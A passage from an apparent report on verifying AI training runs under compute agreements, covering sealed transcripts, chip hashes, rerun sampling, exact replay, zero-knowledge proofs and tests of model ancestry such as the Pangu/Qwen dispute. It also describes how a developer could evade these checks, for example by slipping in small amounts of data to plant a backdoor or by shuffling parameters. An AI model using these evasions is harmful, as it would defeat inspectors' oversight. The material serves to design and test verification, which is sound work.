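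The inspectors choose what to check only after the company has sealed the record. In Xia and colleagues' full design, the choice depends on random numbers that a public service publishes after that point, so neither side can influence it. Their prototype generated the numbers locally. Hashing prevents the company from changing the record to suit the inspectors' questions, but the record could still be false.

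Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that companies also seal the data and settings before a run starts. A company can't know then what parameters the run will produce, so it can't make up an innocent dataset to match the finished model.

### Shavit's scheme for catching undeclared runs

A sealed transcript is only the company's account of its own work, so Shavit wanted to compare it with evidence from the chips. In his scheme, software built into each chip would copy part of the model from the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the chip's owner would have to supply the transcript of a run that produced the copied parameters. A hash without a matching transcript would point to an undeclared run.

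Shavit assumed that each chip would make a copy every ten days on average, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would then have to check about 770 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP. They would need to check only 60 for a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. For a run of 3×10^23 FLOP, the size of GPT-3's 2020 training run, the number rises to 24,300. These odds apply to runs that reach at least twice the agreed limit, since copies made before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation.

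Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 FLOP across a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

The scheme depends on hardware that its owner can't secretly alter. Many chips in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the features that existed. He hoped that tampering would leave damage an inspector could see. Progress since then has been limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feasibility of such mechanisms. It finds that a related design, which uses a guarded processor to record training, still needs research before it could withstand a determined opponent.

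### Whether the declared data produced the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to test a training transcript without rerunning much of the training. They start by tying the run to its dataset. The company hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a small number it chooses to produce a random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would scramble the whole order, so the company can't quietly replace documents afterward and claim the run was the same.

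The inspector then checks whether the model memorized the declared data at the point in training when the developer says it was used. A language model is better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has not trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each stretch of declared data, the advantage should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it.

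Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also found it in three public models called Pythia, where it became clearer as the models got larger. They then forged transcripts for GPT-2 in four ways:

| Forgery | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The parameters jumped at the join, and the later model had not memorized the earlier data |
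| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | The invented checkpoints had not memorized the declared data |
| Skipping part of the declared data | Too few of the declared examples showed the expected jump |
| Adding undeclared data | The parameters moved unusually far, and a rerun gave a different result |

The memorization test needs only 1% of the data in each segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training, excluding any reruns. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 1.3×10^24 FLOP, which would take an independent cluster of 1,000 H100s about five weeks.

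The main weakness of these tests is that they can miss undeclared data. The memorization test can't detect it, because the inspector doesn't know what text to test. A rerun can, but only if the inspector chooses a segment where the data was used. Choi and colleagues concede that an owner could add a modest amount of data in a few segments without detection. That could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A ban on training with a small set of biological sequences would be equally hard to verify this way.

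### Rerunning a random sample

The most direct test is to load a checkpoint, repeat the segment of training up to the next checkpoint and compare the result with that checkpoint. If a share *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false segment is *1 − (1 − f)^n*.

Suppose the example site's owner saves 1,000 checkpoints during the 29-day run. Each segment then covers 42 minutes of training and 10^23 FLOP. The table gives the work needed for a 95% chance of finding a false segment. The last two columns allow for the fact that inspectors wouldn't check the same segment twice:

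| False segments | Checks by the formula | Share of the run to repeat, with 1,000 segments | Share to repeat, with 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% | 26% |

Inspectors therefore need fairly little computation to catch an owner who faked a tenth of the run, but repeating 29 segments of 10^23 FLOP would still keep 1,000 H100s busy for 12 weeks. Shorter segments reduce this work but require storing more checkpoints, and 10,000 checkpoints of 6.7 terabytes each would fill 67 petabytes.

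An owner who cheats only once is harder to catch than it may seem. Xia and colleagues explain that an altered step affects every later step, but the later steps are still correct calculations from the altered parameters. If an owner trained on forbidden data early in the run, the data would influence the finished model, but only one segment of the transcript would be false.

Inspectors might do better by checking suspicious steps first. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by how far each step moved the parameters, then drew part of the sample from the top of the ranking. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the top group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had secretly changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update.

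The effect on audit time was just as uneven. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the ranking cut the time by 49% in one test with altered learning rates and 67% in another, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. The researchers also set the sample sizes using knowledge of the cheating that real inspectors wouldn't have. An owner who knew the ranking method could choose a kind of cheating that it ranks low, so inspectors would still have to draw much of the sample from the whole run.

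### Why honest reruns can disagree

A rerun doesn't always match the original, even if the company has been honest. Chips round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the final result. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

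Chips split long sums among thousands of parallel circuits, and different models of chip combine the parts in different orders, which can change the results slightly. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the arithmetic of Nvidia chips, explains that these differences can build up over a training run until the parameters differ.

Inspectors can accept any rerun that comes close enough to the saved checkpoint. Choi and colleagues take this approach, but they note that it can't detect attacks that change the parameters only slightly, and that such changes might be enough for a dishonest owner to insert a backdoor.

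The alternative is to make the arithmetic identical everywhere. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn did this for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Gensyn's software performs every sum in a fixed order and uses the same rounding rules on all chips. It also calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. The order of the data stays the same even if the cluster grows or shrinks during the run.

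Anyone can now repeat a single step of Open-1B's main training run on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No volunteer could repeat the whole run on one machine, so the company wants many people to check different steps. Together they could eventually check the entire run, which would catch a small addition of data that a random sample of steps could miss.

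Exact replay also works for some larger models. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got bit-for-bit identical results. Their method trains only a small set of added parameters, which is much less demanding than a full training run.

These results partly address critics' doubt that inspectors using Cankaya's system could replay training and not just inference. Replay is possible if the developer plans for it from the start. But Gensyn's fixed order of calculation slows the chips, and a frontier developer would have to accept that slowdown for the whole run. Open-1B is also hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and its developers wanted outsiders to check it.

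Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol, since a company can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. The company could instead seal each batch as the model produces it, but inspectors would then have to replay the model's answers and the scoring as well as the updates. If the model had used a website that has since changed, an exact replay might be impossible.

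### Checking a run without seeing it

Gensyn could publish everything, but most AI companies would refuse to give a rival their code, data and parameters. Shavit proposes that a cluster both sides trust rerun the chosen segments and report only whether they passed. This cluster would resemble the isolated computers in Cankaya's system. Someone would have to build it with chips similar to the company's own, which could be expensive if the company used a proprietary design.

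With a zero-knowledge proof, a company would not have to share the transcript. This cryptographic method lets the company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The inspector can check the proof with much less work than the original calculation. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a survey, describes one system that proves individual training steps and combines the proofs, and another that checks properties of the training data without revealing the data or the model.

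Creating the proof takes the most computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that researchers long considered such proofs impractical for large neural networks, and that most early work covered much simpler models. It also notes that a proof can hide the data but not the training method, which the inspector must know to check the proof. Many companies treat their training method as a trade secret.

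Some newer work handles larger models but proves less about them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a company prove how well a sealed language model predicts a public set of texts. An inspector could use this to confirm a test score, but not to determine which data the model was trained on.

### Comparing models to find their ancestry

A complete transcript also establishes a model's lineage. Shavit would require every run to begin with parameters generated by a public random number generator from a short seed, so that inspectors could reproduce them. Otherwise, an owner could split a long run into short ones and present the final parameters of each as the random starting parameters of the next. Fine-tuning would need an exception, with the run's transcript linked to the parent model's.

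If the transcript is missing or in dispute, inspectors can compare the models' parameters, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) do in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose numbering is arbitrary, because a developer could shuffle them along with their connections and the model would work exactly as before. If two models started from different random parameters, units in the same position should therefore be similar only by chance. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 57 usually still resembles unit 57 of the original.

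The test finds the best match for each unit and calculates a p-value, the probability of such an orderly match between unrelated models. Among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

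An owner can defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed another. In many models, each layer has two sets of connections that an owner must shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. The new test matches the units using each set separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still recognized a copy after the researchers replaced any one of the model's 32 layers and retrained that layer from scratch. The new test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were close to what chance would produce.

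Inspectors may have access to a model only through its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspected parent model and its suspected copy the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They repeat the comparison with a group of control models in place of the parent. The test reports a match if the parent's output matches the copy's significantly more often than every control's does.

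The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random from a varied collection, more than 90% of the reported matches were wrong. Using more prompts helped the test find more real descendants but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. In one of the two collections, 383 of the 531 models were descendants. If inspectors searched a market with few descendants, a larger share of the matches would be false. The researchers didn't test the method on models whose owners deliberately disguise their answers.

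*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether another model descends from it. A model predicts the examples it saw later in training slightly better than earlier ones, and its descendants inherit this pattern. The test checks whether the suspected descendant also predicts the parent's later training examples better. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model should show no trend.

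The trend is weak, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but enough examples make it clear. The test needs the parent's data order, which a training transcript would contain. It can also work from text alone, although the version that needs no retraining requires several hundred thousand tokens.

The same method exposed an error in a declared dataset. According to its documentation, one Pythia model trained on a version of a public dataset with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10^-60) that it had trained on the version with duplicates. The error was probably an honest mistake, and it had gone unnoticed even though researchers often use the model to study training.

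| Test | What inspectors need | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' parameters | 210 pairs from 21 models | All 69 related pairs identified |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from the controls | More than 600, with up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of reported matches correct; 80–90% of descendants found |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's data order and access to the suspected copy | More than 40 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters | A p-value of 10^-8 or less in all but six cases |

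Most of Kuditipudi and colleagues' weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so an owner who escaped the test this way would be left with a worse model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach of comparing answers. Its method produces a short list of possible relatives that includes all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence.

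Zhu and colleagues' tests show that two models are related but not which came first, and both might descend from a third model. Inspectors would need dated hashes or other records to work out the order.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had recently published Pangu's parameters. The group measured how widely the parameters a model uses to relate words to one another varied in each layer. The pattern across Pangu's layers had a correlation of 0.927 with the pattern in Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group concluded that Huawei had expanded Alibaba's model and trained it further.

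Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, Reuters reported. The lab said it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, and that Pangu was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said it had followed the license terms of the open-source code it used, but did not say which code that was. A reply on GitHub in the name of the Pangu team added that HonestAGI's method also gave high scores to other pairs of models from different companies.

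That last objection is serious, because the strength of a 0.927 correlation as evidence depends on how similar unrelated models are by the same measure. Developers often use similar designs and training methods, which could produce similar patterns in unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues ran into a related problem with a simple comparison of models' answers, in which a descendant of Llama 2 looked less like Llama 2 than some unrelated models did.

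Huawei's denial was also weak evidence, since a company that had copied the model would probably have said the same. The parameters of both models were public, so outsiders could have run a test that matched individual units, which would have been more informative than HonestAGI's. Huawei could have answered even more convincingly with a sealed transcript. Inspectors would have generated the starting parameters from the declared seed and rerun the first few segments, where a model built from Qwen would have looked nothing like a randomly initialized one.

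### Distillation leaves no shared parameters

A company can also transfer a model's abilities without copying its parameters. In distillation, a new model (the student) starts from random parameters and learns from the answers of an existing model (the teacher). Zhu and colleagues deliberately count the student and teacher as independent, so their tests would classify them that way even if the student learned everything from the teacher.

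Comparing two models' answers may show that they are similar, but it is poor evidence that one was distilled from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Much of the text on the internet now comes from chatbots, so one model may also have learned from another's answers without its developer intending it.

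Distillation matters for any limit on computation. Suppose a company has a teacher model with a trillion parameters, which took 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training data. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so generating the data would take 2×10^24 FLOP. The example site could do this in 14 hours at 40% utilization. The company could then train a student model on the data with 10^25 FLOP and declare only that run, even though the student depended on a model that took ten times as much computation to train.

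A declaration could close part of this gap by listing the source of all synthetic data, as the EU's public summary does for models on the market. Inspectors could then give the declared teacher model a sample of the original questions and check that its answers match the synthetic data. They could also look for that data in sealed traffic records from the teacher's site, if the site had network taps like those Cankaya and colleagues propose.

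Neither check would detect that the company had secretly collected the answers from a competitor's chatbot. The transcript would still show that the student trained on the declared text, and a rerun would match perfectly. Only the stated origin of the text would be false, and the calculation doesn't depend on where the text came from.

### Other runs and harmful data

A perfect transcript proves that the declared run could have produced the model, but not that the company trained nothing else. Shavit acknowledges this limit for companies that publish transcripts voluntarily, and his scheme relies on hashes from the chips to find other runs. Without those hashes, inspectors would have to account for the rest of the chips' time by other means.

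Reruns could help with that accounting by exposing an owner who understates utilization. At 40% utilization, a segment of 10^23 FLOP takes 42 minutes, but an owner who declared 30% would report 56 minutes. If inspectors reran the segment on an identical cluster and finished in 42 minutes, the owner would have to explain the other 14 minutes. The comparison would be less exact on a smaller cluster, where communication between chips takes a different share of the time. Baker and colleagues still list estimating the best achievable utilization and detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as open problems.

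Verifying a dataset also doesn't show that it is harmless. If an agreement bans a list of specific biological sequences, inspectors can search for exact copies fairly reliably, but a ban on "dangerous" data requires judgment. A run of 10^26 FLOP might use 16.7 trillion tokens, or 16.7 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flagged one document in 100,000 would leave inspectors with 167,000 harmless documents to review, and it could still miss a dangerous one in unfamiliar wording.

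A model can also combine facts from many harmless documents into something dangerous, so even a perfect filter would not be enough. Inspectors worried about a particular ability would have to test the finished model for it.
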